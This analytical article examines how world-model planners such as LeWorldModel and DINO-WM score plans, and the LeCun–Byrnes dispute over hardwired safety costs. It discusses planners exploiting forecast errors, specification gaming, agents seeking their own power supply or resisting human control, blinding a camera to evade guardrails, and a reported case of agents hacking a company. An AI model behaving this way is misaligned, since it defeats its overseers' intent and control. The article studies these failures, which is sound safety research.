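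The usual tests also set nearby goals. The goal image is typically taken from the same log as the starting point, 25 steps later, so at least one sequence of actions is known to reach it. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) notes that LeWorldModel's published materials describe two protocols, one with goals 25 frames ahead and a budget of 50 steps, the other with goals 100 frames ahead and a budget of 150 steps, so success rates from different papers may not be comparable.

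V-JEPA 2-AC has worked on real robots. Assran and colleagues tried it on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed nothing to its training data, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory. The arm reached its target position every time. Its average success rates with objects were:

| Task | Cup | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp the object | 65% | 25% |
| Move the object while holding it | 75% | 75% |
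| Pick it up and place it elsewhere | 80% | 65% |

The arm did better at picking up and placing an object than at grasping alone, even though the longer task includes grasping. The intermediate goal images that people supplied for the longer task may have helped, but with 20 trials the difference could easily be due to chance.

Besides long horizons, Assran and colleagues list camera position as a limitation. The model has to work out from the image which way the robot's axes point, and sometimes the robot's base is out of view. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. They also note that language is a more natural way to give instructions than a goal image. Success rates alone can't show whether a grasp failed because the distance was misleading, because the planner exploited an error in the model's forecast, or because the movement was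 imprecise.

### Does the distance rank plans correctly?

A planner's cost has to rank plans correctly, but its exact values don't matter. Wang and colleagues call this property decision-metric alignment. For each of 30 pairs of start and goal, they drew 64 random plans and ran them in the simulator. They then compared the plans' ranking by latent cost with their ranking by real cost, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. LeWorldModel's average correlation was 0.280 on Push-T, 0.504 on Reacher and 0.549 on two-room navigation. They got no usable figure for Cube because random plans rarely touch the cube, which leaves most of the real costs tied.

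These are modest correlations, and on Push-T they shrank during the search. The table compares LeWorldModel with DA-LeWM, a version by Wang and colleagues that also learns to predict which action led from one embedding to the next and which action leads toward a goal:

| Plans compared on Push-T | LeWorldModel | DA-LeWM |
|---|---|---|
| First random plans | 0.403 | 0.536 |
| Halfway through the search | 0.227 | 0.253 |
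| Final survivors | 0.036 | −0.011 |

The first row differs from the earlier figure of 0.280 because this test used a different set of 15 pairs. Among the final survivors, predicted cost was unrelated to the real outcome.

DA-LeWM's correlation fell just as far as LeWorldModel's, but DA-LeWM completed 92.7% of trials and LeWorldModel 49.3%, so the fall may not indicate exploitation. Both had trained for a single pass through the data, which explains LeWorldModel's low score. Since DA-LeWM succeeded so often with a correlation of zero among its final plans, those plans were probably all about equally good. A better ranking of the early plans may matter more, because it steers the rest of the search.

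*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) reports a starker result for scenes in which the moving object fills a small part of the image. Over 30 scenes with 64 random plans each, the plain model's costs had a correlation of −0.02 with the simulator's. Extra training to recover actions from embeddings raised the correlation to 0.84. But a variant that ranked the plans even better succeeded 7.8 percentage points less often, so how well a model ranks random plans doesn't fully predict how well a planner will do.

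### Why the distance can overlook an object

An embedding can contain a cube's exact position and still give it almost no influence on the cost. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, prove this with a simple construction. Here is a two-number version. Let q be the cube's position and u something irrelevant, such as the lighting, both varying independently and by the same amount. The encoder outputs u and α·q, so the squared distance between two embeddings is

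(u − u′)² + α² · (q − q′)²

If α is 0.1, a decoder can recover the cube's position perfectly by multiplying the second number by 10. But the cube contributes only about 1% of the squared distance on average, and if u and q are normally distributed, the squared distance has a correlation of about 0.01 with the cube's own squared distance. A planner that minimizes the distance would mostly match the lighting.

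This construction explains why an encoder can mislead a planner even after passing a common check, in which researchers train a small network to read positions from the encoder's embeddings. In the Push-T tests by Wang and colleagues, these readings were almost equally accurate for several versions of the model, although the versions' success rates ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%.

To measure the problem in trained models, Hu and colleagues correlated distances between embeddings with distances in the true state of the task, such as the object's position and angle. They compared LeWorldModel with DINO-WM, a planner that borrows a frozen encoder from a general image model. They also tested SCALE, their modification of LeWorldModel. The success rates are averages over five search budgets:

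| Task | Correlation, LeWorldModel | Correlation, DINO-WM | Success, LeWorldModel | Success, DINO-WM | Success, SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 | 0.70 | 63.9% | 51.7% | 68.3% |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.46 | 78.8% | 73.3% | 81.4% |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.46 | 64.3% | 62.5% | 70.8% |
| Two-room navigation | 0.41 | 0.85 | 82.5% | 98.2% | 92.7% |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.50 | 80.9% | 90.4% | 83.4% |

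On Push-T, DINO-WM's distances were much better aligned than LeWorldModel's, but it succeeded less often. Its forecasts were about eight times less accurate relative to the spread of outcomes, and well-aligned distances don't help much when the planner applies them to inaccurate forecasts.

Hu and colleagues separate the two sources of error in a theorem. Suppose a planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost from M candidates. Its true squared distance from the goal exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

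2 · s(q) · √(M · (1 − ρ)) + [2 · s(q) / s(z)] · (2 · C · ε + ε²)

Here ρ is the correlation, across the candidates, between the squared distance to the goal in the embedding space and the squared distance in the true state, and s(z) and s(q) are the standard deviations of those two squared distances. C is the largest embedding distance between a real outcome and the goal, and ε is the largest forecast error. The first term is zero when the encoder's distances are perfectly correlated with the true ones, and the second is zero when the forecasts are perfect.

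With 300 candidates and a correlation of 0.9, the first term alone is about 11 standard deviations, so the bound is too loose to predict performance. The term's growth with M does reflect a real risk, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a plan for which the distance is badly wrong.

SCALE adds a training term equal to 1 minus the correlation between embedding distances and true distances. It improved LeWorldModel on all five tasks with both search methods, though the gain on Reacher with ordinary CEM was only 0.3 points. A control used the same true positions but only trained the embeddings so that the positions could be read from them. It improved on LeWorldModel in seven of the ten combinations of task and search method, but did worse on PointMaze with both methods. On Push-T it slightly beat SCALE, so making positions readable has some value by itself.

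### Prediction error and success

Developers usually judge a world model by its prediction error on held-out logs. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) points out that this error measures how well the model predicts futures that happened, while a planner has to compare alternative futures from the same starting point.

You et al. trained three models on Push-T that differed only in their random seed. Their validation errors were similar (0.0089, 0.0101 and 0.0103), but their success rates ranged from 78% to 92%. Within a single training run, the checkpoint with the lowest error succeeded in 90% of trials, while the checkpoint from one epoch earlier succeeded in 98%. Across all runs, the rank correlation between error and success was 0.024. Accuracy on the states reached by the planner's own candidate plans correlated with success at 0.62.

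This evidence is weaker than it sounds. If each success rate came from 50 trials, chance would typically move it by about 5 points, which could account for much of the 14-point spread. The experiment had 12 runs over two tasks, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. You et al. also tried choosing models by the more promising measure, but this did no better than choosing them by success.

Zhang and colleagues found a larger gap by changing the world model's design. Their model, SALT, had one-step errors 1.48 to 2.19 times LeWorldModel's, but it averaged 92.7% over the four usual tasks, compared with 82.7% for LeWorldModel. For any given action, SALT's next embedding is a matrix times the current one plus a constant, so a small error passes through each step in a predictable way. On Push-T, the measured factor by which each model could amplify an early error grew 4.28-fold over 20 steps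 for SALT and 8.74-fold for LeWorldModel.

SALT also trains on its own five-step forecasts. Training LeWorldModel the same way lowered its average from 82.7% to 77.8%, but You and colleagues found that a similar change raised success on Push-T from 84.7% to 91.3%. Whether multi-step training helps seems to depend on the model and the task.

### Are the chosen plans overrated?

Zhang and colleagues came closest to counting model exploitation in LeWorldModel, which failed 52 of 150 Cube trials. For each failure, they compared the average predicted cost of CEM's best plans just before the agent acted with the same average after the first round of the next search, which started from a new camera image. In 35 of the 52 failures, the second average was more than five times the first, so the plans had looked good until the agent saw the result.

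These failures made up 23.3% of LeWorldModel's trials but only 2.0% of SALT's, and SALT completed every trial that LeWorldModel did. The count is rough because neither cost in the ratio is the realized cost of the plan the agent carried out. The second cost also comes from a search that has barely begun, so it would tend to be higher even if the forecasts had been right. Zhang and colleagues chose the fivefold threshold after looking at some of LeWorldModel's failures, and they don't give the ratio for successful trials. The remaining 17 failures could have several causes. If the cost stayed low, the encoder may have represented failure much like success. If the cost was high from the start, the search may never have found a plan with a low predicted cost.

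*Search or Scoring?* (2026) compares DINO-WM's predicted and realized costs on 112 tasks from Metaworld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The plans that CEM chose all had low predicted costs, whether they succeeded or failed. Their realized costs did separate the successes from the failures, so the encoder could distinguish bad outcomes from good ones once they had occurred.

In one task the arm had to open a door:

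| Plan | Predicted cost | Realized cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM's cheapest candidate | 0.79 | 1.67 | Door opened much too little |
| A known solution | 1.00 | Not reported | Success |
| Plan found by a method called Restrict | 1.01 | 0.35 | Success |

The decoded image of the forecast for CEM's candidate showed the door open, as in the goal. This plan looked best of the three in the forecasts but had the worst actual outcome. Across the tasks, most of Restrict's choices turned out better than predicted, while the same world model's predictions for CEM's choices were too optimistic. Ordinary noise is unlikely to explain this difference. CEM appears to have selected plans whose predicted outcomes were too favorable.

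A Push-T failure from the same study had the opposite cause. The model correctly predicted that CEM's plan would fail and that a known solution would succeed, but CEM never sampled a plan as good as that solution. More search would have helped here, but it might have worsened the results on the door task.

### A distance that ignores walls

The clearest evidence against the fixed distance itself comes from navigation. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, studied a ball that has to pass through a doorway to reach a goal in the next room. They placed the ball at every legal position, took an image and computed its distance from the goal image, without using any forecasts. The distance was a good guide near the goal, but further away it could be smaller for a spot just across the wall from the goal than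 for one on the way to the door.

A planner that looks only a few steps ahead can get stuck where every route to the door first raises the cost. With the ordinary distance, the planner succeeded in 21 of 25 trials when the ball started in the goal's room and in 6 of 25 when it started in the other room.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos then changed only the cost, keeping the same encoder, world model and search. Overall success rose from 27 to 49 of 50 trials. Fixing 22 of the 23 failures this way is much stronger evidence about their cause than a correlation would be. In a U-shaped maze, success rose from 41 to 48 of 50.

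### Repairs that keep the distance and repairs that replace it

Several of these methods improve the embeddings without changing the planner's formula. PhyLatent and SCALE both use the simulator's record of true positions during training, as does a method by You and colleagues that trains a linear readout of the state. The readout added 7.8 points on Cube but only 1.2 on Reacher, where the original model was already near its limit. After training, these planners need only images. Training them outside a simulator would require another way to measure positions, because a camera doesn't record them. DA-LeWM avoids this by learning from logged actions. After ten passes through the data, it reached 98.7% on Push-T and 80.7% on Cube.

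The true positions also have to cover everything that might matter. For two-room navigation, PhyLatent trained only on the agent's position, and its success fell sharply when the researchers changed the background or textures.

Other repairs replace the distance with a learned cost. Mylonas and Spyropoulos pass the embeddings through a small network A, the adapter, and use the average squared difference between A(ẑ) and A(z(goal)) as the cost. They train the adapter on the planner's own runs so that later images in a successful run usually get a lower cost than earlier ones. Training begins with the ball near the goal and gradually moves its starting points outward. For the two rooms this took 6,121 runs, of which 5,721 succeeded. The training also required a signal indicating which runs had succeeded.

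Bai and Xiong instead learn a cost from the order of images in existing logs. For a present embedding s and a goal embedding g, it is

d(s, g) = ‖f(s) − f(g)‖ + max over k of max(0, h(k, s) − h(k, g))

where f and h are learned. Training pushes d toward the number of steps between two images in the same log, and makes it large for images from different logs. The second term lets the cost of getting from s to g differ from the cost of getting back, which an ordinary distance can't do.

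This cost works well for navigation but badly for pushing:

| Task | LeWorldModel, fixed distance | New model, learned cost | New model, fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-room navigation | 97.4% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| Reacher | 96.0% | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| Push-T | 83.6% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

On Push-T, the learned cost tracked elapsed time better than the fixed distance did, with a correlation of 0.914 against 0.785, but it produced a worse planner. Nearly all its failures came after the agent had touched the block. There were about 14 such failures in 50 trials, compared with 6 for the fixed distance. The block must be turned to a precise angle, and a cost trained to measure elapsed time may barely penalize small errors in angle. The small gain on Reacher depended on averaging the cost along the plan. In a single run that scored only the final state, the learned cost reached 74%, compared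 with 86% for LeWorldModel.

Elapsed time is a proxy for progress, as a game's score is for winning the race. Both learned costs are still zero for a perfect match and never negative, so no plan can score better than the goal itself. But other states can also score zero if the learned part discards what distinguishes them from the goal. The adapter is also vulnerable because it trains on embeddings of real images but has to score predicted ones during planning, and CEM can search for predictions to which it assigns too low a cost.

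Bai and Xiong's results suggest a way to avoid this problem. On Cube, their training raised the success rate from 68.0% to 82.2% while the planner still used the fixed distance. The learned cost shaped the embeddings, but the search did not optimize it.

Penalizing plans that leave the training data addresses exploited forecasts more directly. You and colleagues suggest such a penalty but don't test it in their main experiments. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* brings the final plan back within the allowed range of actions and adds a decoder that extracts a description of the end state from the forecast and compares it with the goal. The decoder might give more weight to the block's position, but if the forecast is wrong, the extracted position will be wrong too.

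### Which failures count as gaming?

A failure counts as gaming if the agent's own score indicated success, the task's purpose was not achieved, and the optimization selected for the error. The failures below all meet the second condition, so the table covers the other two:

| Failure | Did the planner's score indicate success? | Did the search select for the error? |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel leaves the cube 10.00 cm away | Unknown before acting; the realized cost was high | Not shown |
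| LeWorldModel's forecasts reverse two cube plans | Yes | Possibly, but this is one comparison |
| LeWorldModel fails after a change of appearance | Unknown | No evidence; the researchers introduced the change |
| LeWorldModel's predicted costs jump in 35 Cube failures | Probably, before acting | Plausible, but nobody compared the errors with those of other plans |
| DINO-WM's plan for opening the door | Yes | Yes, judging by the pattern across Metaworld |
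| DINO-WM finds no good plan on Push-T | No | No |
| The ball stays on the wrong side of the wall | Only in part; the cost was lower than nearby, not close to zero | Yes |
| The learned temporal cost fails on Push-T | Unknown | Unknown |

The table omits the low rank correlations and the weak link between validation error and success because they describe models rather than particular failures. Both results show that a planner's cost can be a poor guide, which makes gaming possible.

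Only the door failure passes the whole test, and it is model exploitation. The ball behind the wall comes closest to gaming the fixed cost, since the search reliably drove the ball to a place where the cost was misleadingly low. But the planner was stuck at the lowest cost within its reach. It had not found a way to satisfy the cost without doing the task, because a longer plan through the door would have achieved a lower cost under the same formula. None of these studies reports a planner that brought its realized cost close to zero and still failed the task.

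## The argument over whether a hardwired cost prevents gaming

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and now chair of the world-model company AMI Labs, argues that an agent built to minimize fixed costs is controllable by construction because it can do nothing else. LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2-AC descend from an architecture LeCun proposed in 2022, so the argument is partly about them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that a fixed cost is only as good as what its designers wrote, and that nobody knows what they should write.

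### LeCun's claim

The position has become stronger over time. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) required that neither learning nor outside modification could change the basic part of the agent's cost, so that the agent's behavior could not drift. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) split the cost into a task objective, which measures how far the agent is from its goal, and guardrail objectives, which penalize harm. The guardrails apply to every step of the predicted trajectory, and LeCun wrote that they can make a system "safe by construction".

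In a 2026 talk at ETH Zürich, LeCun contrasted planners that have built-in guardrails with large language models. He argued that developers make language models safe by fine-tuning, which some prompt can always undo. A planner with guardrails, he said, "can do nothing but optimize the guardrail objectives and the task objective", so nobody can jailbreak it. Brown University (2026) quotes a related remark from an April lecture that acting without being able to predict the consequences might be dangerous.

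LeCun attributes recent accidents to badly built environments. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, and blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. These agents were not planners of the kind LeCun proposes. But his diagnosis is hard to reconcile with the safety claim, because the boat that circled a lagoon for points was also doing exactly what its designers had asked. Restricting an agent to following its request doesn't help if the request itself is flawed.

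### The cost module

LeCun's 2022 design gives each state s a cost with two parts:

C(s) = Σ u(i) · IC(i, s) + Σ v(j) · TC(j, s)

The IC terms make up the intrinsic cost, which training never changes. For a robot, they might measure excessive force, dangerous heat or a low battery. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also includes violations of hard-coded behavioral constraints. The TC terms make up the critic, a trainable network that predicts future intrinsic cost. The weights u and v set how much each term counts at the moment.

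To train the critic, the agent stores states along with the intrinsic cost of each. It then takes an old state s(τ), looks up the intrinsic cost δ steps later, and adjusts the critic to reduce

‖IC(s(τ + δ)) − TC(s(τ))‖²

This is close to how Dreamer and MuZero learn their value functions. The stored states can be ones the agent observed or ones its world model generated.

Present planners contain only part of this:

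| Part | LeCun's proposal | LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Task cost | Intrinsic terms and learned subgoal terms | Distance to the goal image's embedding |
| Guardrails | Terms in the intrinsic cost | None in the cost; V-JEPA 2-AC caps the size of each motion |
| Outcomes beyond the plan | Critic | None; people supply intermediate goal images for V-JEPA 2-AC's longer tasks |
| Who sets the weights | A separate network, the configurator | The designers |
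| Quick reactions | A policy trained to copy the planner's choices | None |

The configurator weakens the claim that the intrinsic cost is immutable. It can't rewrite a guardrail term, but it sets the term's weight, and a guardrail with a weight of zero has no effect. LeCun warned that complicated adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the guardrails hard to control. A minimum weight for guardrails wouldn't be enough, because the configurator could still raise the critic's weight. Suppose a plan breaks a guardrail, which adds 10 to the cost, and lowers the critic's estimate by 3. With both weights at 1, the plan raises the total cost by 7. If the configurator raises the critic's weight to 4, the same plan lowers the total by 2, even though the guardrail's weight hasn't changed.

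A hard limit would prevent that trade, because the planner would reject any plan whose predicted guardrail cost exceeded it, however good the plan was otherwise. The 2026 talk describes an agent that has to obey its guardrails, which sounds like a hard limit, but the 2022 formula adds the terms together.

### Byrnes's objection

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) accepts that a good intrinsic cost probably exists, since human brains seem to have something like one and people are sometimes kind. Byrnes guesses that the human version would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, but nobody knows what those lines are.

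Some of the drives in LeCun's paper would work against human control. One example is a cost that rises as the battery runs down. If an agent plans far enough ahead to predict that people might not recharge it, securing its own power supply has a lower expected cost than relying on them. A curiosity drive gives it a similar reason to avoid depending on people for new experiences. Researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence, in which very different goals all make it useful to stay running and gain control of resources.

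Removing the troublesome drives doesn't solve the problem. An agent may need curiosity to learn at all, as results from the agents that never found a key in *Montezuma's Revenge* suggest, and a goal as ordinary as designing a better solar cell creates the same incentives. LeCun answers in his slides that intelligence is not correlated with a desire to dominate. He may be right, but Byrnes's argument requires only an agent that can easily lower some other cost by gaining control.

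The drives that are supposed to make the agent kind are harder to assess, because LeCun describes them in a few phrases, such as finding human praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. Byrnes had to guess at an implementation:

1. People watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether a nearby person is happy, in pain or praising the robot.
2. The designers combine the ratings into one score and train a network to predict it.
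3. They freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost.

A robot that strapped people to beds and gave them endless heroin might score very well, since they would be cheerful and grateful. It might also learn to edit films of happy people until an odd visual texture raised the score higher than any real person could.

The film example resembles a real failure, in which the robot pushing a green object found an arm movement that its trained classifier mistook for success. Freezing the classifier would have made things worse, because the designers could no longer have corrected it with examples of that movement. "Hardwired" can describe either a formula for motor force, which contains nothing learned, or a frozen network that recognizes joy, which is a learned reward that no longer updates.

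Byrnes argues that LeCun's sketch, followed as written, would almost certainly produce an AI that wants to kill people. This claim depends on guesses about the implementation and on an agent far more capable than any present planner. LeWorldModel, for example, plans only 25 actions ahead, which is too short a horizon for schemes involving its power supply. Byrnes also argues that nobody has proposed an intrinsic cost that gives strong reason to expect a good result. This second claim is much easier to defend, and it is enough to undermine the claim that a highly capable agent would be "safe by construction".

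### A fixed cost over a changing encoder

One reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out that the intrinsic cost would receive the agent's internal representation of the world, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this raises a new difficulty, because the representation changes as the encoder keeps learning, while the cost has to stay the same.

Suppose one number in the embedding tracks how close the robot's arm is to a person, and a guardrail penalizes high values of that number. After further training, the encoder might spread the same information over several other numbers and use the original one to track lighting. The unchanged formula would then penalize bright rooms.

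The goal distance used by present planners is less fragile. Suppose further training merely rotates all the embeddings, which can be written as multiplying each one by a rotation matrix R. Then

‖R·ẑ − R·z(goal)‖² = ‖ẑ − z(goal)‖²

The distance stays the same because the new encoder also processes the goal image. A guardrail that applies fixed weights w to a single embedding will usually give a different score, since w·(R·z) generally differs from w·z. Training that stretches the embedding space or discards information can damage both.

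LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2-AC avoid the difficulty for now because their encoders don't change after training. It would return if designers retrained a planner on its own attempts, which is the obvious way to fill gaps in its logs. Because V-JEPA 2-AC's encoder and predictor train separately, designers could partly avoid the difficulty by retraining only the predictor. The forecasts would improve and the guardrails would keep their meaning, but the encoder would still miss whatever it misses now.

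### Replies to the objection

Another commenter argued that immutability is a matter of degree. If engineers replace an immutable module between versions, it is in effect learning very slowly, and they could slow the rest of the agent's learning to match. The critic, the tools for inspecting the agent and the people around it would then have time to keep up. The commenter suggested that the upper levels of the world model might have to stay nearly the same for about five years at a time. That would keep the cost's meaning stable but give up much of the benefit of an agent that learns.

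Several proposals change the architecture or the cost:

- Separate networks could translate the agent's internal states into text, so that people could check what a state represents before a cost term relies on it.
- The cost could predict how people today would judge an outcome if they were well informed and nobody had manipulated them. This rules out the heroin example, because people today would reject it. But an agent may understand that standard perfectly well and still be hard to point at it.
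- The cost could penalize unfamiliar plans. Byrnes sees some promise in this but expects the simple versions to stop an agent from doing anything new, including research.

That last trade-off is much milder for a robot arm that moves cups, because it has little need for unprecedented plans. You et al. suggested the same kind of penalty for joint-embedding planners.

LeCun replies that safety comes from repeated engineering. In the Harvard slides, he proposes solving alignment through trial and error in sandboxed systems, and compares designing objectives to making laws. He has also compared AI with turbojets, which engineers made reliable by continual refinement rather than by solving safety once. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that with proper safety standards AI development is safer than building jets, and that AI will advance gradually in many areas, so no overwhelmingly powerful system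 will appear suddenly (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a Korean news report).

For present planners this reply is convincing. Mylonas and Spyropoulos, for example, replaced the distance formula and fixed nearly all the failures in which the ball got stuck behind a wall. The only loss was some computing time. This approach works as long as failures are visible and survivable, and the real disagreement between LeCun and Byrnes is over whether they will be. Byrnes worries that capability research could finish first, so that people would know how to build powerful agents but not safe ones, and that a patch for one strange input does little against the next.

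The engineering reply also changes the original claim. If designers expect to find the right guardrails by trial and error, the first versions will have the wrong ones, and the agent will minimize those costs just as reliably. The comparison to laws has the same problem, since companies find loopholes in laws and legislatures have to keep amending them.

### What hardwiring removes

A fixed cost does prevent some failures. The agent can't rewrite it, and the agent's objective doesn't drift as it learns. Users can't persuade the agent to ignore a guardrail, as they sometimes can with a language model. Where the cost is a written formula, there is also no reward network to train, so the agent can't develop an error like the inflated experience points that led Kieto's heroes to stop fighting.

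In most recorded cases of specification gaming, though, the agent left the formula alone and found an unintended way to score well under it. The scoring rule in *CoastRunners* was fixed, and so was the reward for the height of the red Lego block's bottom face. BYOL-Explore also had a fixed formula, computed over embeddings, and still learned to do nothing in front of random noise.

An agent can also change the inputs to the formula without changing the formula itself. Another comment on Byrnes's essay gives the example of people who arrange not to hear about the harm they cause. For a robot, the simplest version is blocking its camera. The goal distance is partly protected against this, because a black image doesn't look like the goal. A guardrail lacks that protection, because it gives its best score whenever no harm shows up in the embedding, even if harm is happening out of view.

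### The critic brings learned value back

LeCun's claim is simplest for an agent whose plans reach the goal, but planning that far is impractical for longer tasks. LeWorldModel did much worse on distant goals in tests by Fu and colleagues. A planner could forecast further, but errors would accumulate. People could instead supply intermediate goals, as they do for V-JEPA 2-AC, or the planner could use a critic to estimate what happens after the forecast ends, as LeCun's paper proposes.

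When a task runs much longer than the planner's forecast, the critic supplies most of the score. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, each with an intrinsic cost of about 1, and the planner forecasts 25 of them. The fixed formula computes 25 points and the critic estimates the other 975, so the designers have hardwired 2.5% of the total that the search minimizes. DreamerV3 can depend on its critic to a similar degree.

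A critic can learn the wrong thing even if the intrinsic cost is perfect, as the CoinRun agent's critic did when it learned to value the end wall. Byrnes expects a planner to make this worse, because it searches many plans for the ones the critic rates highest, and those will include some the critic overrates. The temporal cost that Bai and Xiong trained for Push-T tracked progress through the logs well but still led to bad plans.

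Rare harms are especially hard for a critic to learn to predict. Designers will try to keep injuries out of the training data, so the guardrail cost will be zero in almost every stored state, and a critic trained on those states can predict zero everywhere with hardly any error. MuZero's networks could do the same with reward in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and as a result the agent never found the key. An agent with such a critic would have no warning of a harm that lies beyond the end of its forecast.

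Training on imagined states adds to this. If the world model wrongly predicts that a fall ends safely, the formula correctly assigns a low intrinsic cost to the imagined state, and the critic learns that low cost as if the fall were really safe.

The policy in LeCun's design raises a more basic problem for the safety claim. It learns to copy the planner's choices and then acts without using the world model or the cost, so no guardrail checks its actions. If it copied good behavior in familiar situations and misapplies it in a new one, that is goal misgeneralization. The claim that the agent can do nothing but minimize its costs therefore holds only while it is planning.

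### Guardrails apply to predicted states

Even while the agent plans, a guardrail can't examine the future itself, only the world model's forecast of it. Here is an invented example in which a robot has to carry a hot drink past someone's hand:

| Plan | Task cost | Predicted guardrail cost | Real guardrail cost | Predicted total | Real total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go around the hand | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
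| Go straight across | 1 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 |

The forecast for the second plan no longer includes the hand, so the plan passes the check and the robot carries it out. Making the guardrail's weight a thousand times larger changes nothing, because the predicted cost it multiplies is zero, and a hard limit doesn't help either.

Kwon and colleagues measured a similar fading in their driving simulator, where obstacles became harder to detect in the forecasts. A guardrail that reads the same embeddings would also be worse at detecting them.

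Search increases the danger when breaking a rule is a shortcut. Suppose the forecast misses the violation in 5% of unsafe plans, independently for each plan, and every unsafe plan is quicker than every safe one. The chance that at least one violation goes undetected is 40% if the search considers 10 unsafe plans and over 99% if it considers 100. The planner then picks an undetected unsafe plan because its remaining cost is lower than that of any safe plan. Real numbers would differ because similar plans tend to share errors, but a guardrail that catches 95% of unsafe plans can still fail in nearly every decision.

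A safety margin can deal with small errors. Let G be the guardrail cost, K the most that G can change per unit of distance in the embedding space, and ε the largest forecast error. Then

G(real) ≤ G(predicted) + K · ε

If the limit is 10, K is 2 and ε is 1.5, any plan with a predicted cost of up to 7 is sure to stay within the limit. But ε has to bound the error for every plan the search chooses, including unfamiliar ones, where the error could be any size. The margin also fails if the encoder never represented the danger, because G is then low for the real embedding too.

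LeCun's slides include some defenses. The world model could predict several possible futures, and the planner could prepare for the worst of them. This would help when a person might step forward, provided the model includes that possibility. The same slides list planning with inaccurate world models and preventing bad plans where the model is uncertain as unsolved problems, and the claim "safe by construction" depends on solving them.

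Some limits don't depend on the world model's predictions. V-JEPA 2-AC's cap on the size of each motion applies to the command itself, so prediction errors can't hide a violation. A force sensor that cuts the motors also works without the world model, but only after contact. Neither would stop a short, gentle movement that is about to tip hot coffee onto someone's hand.
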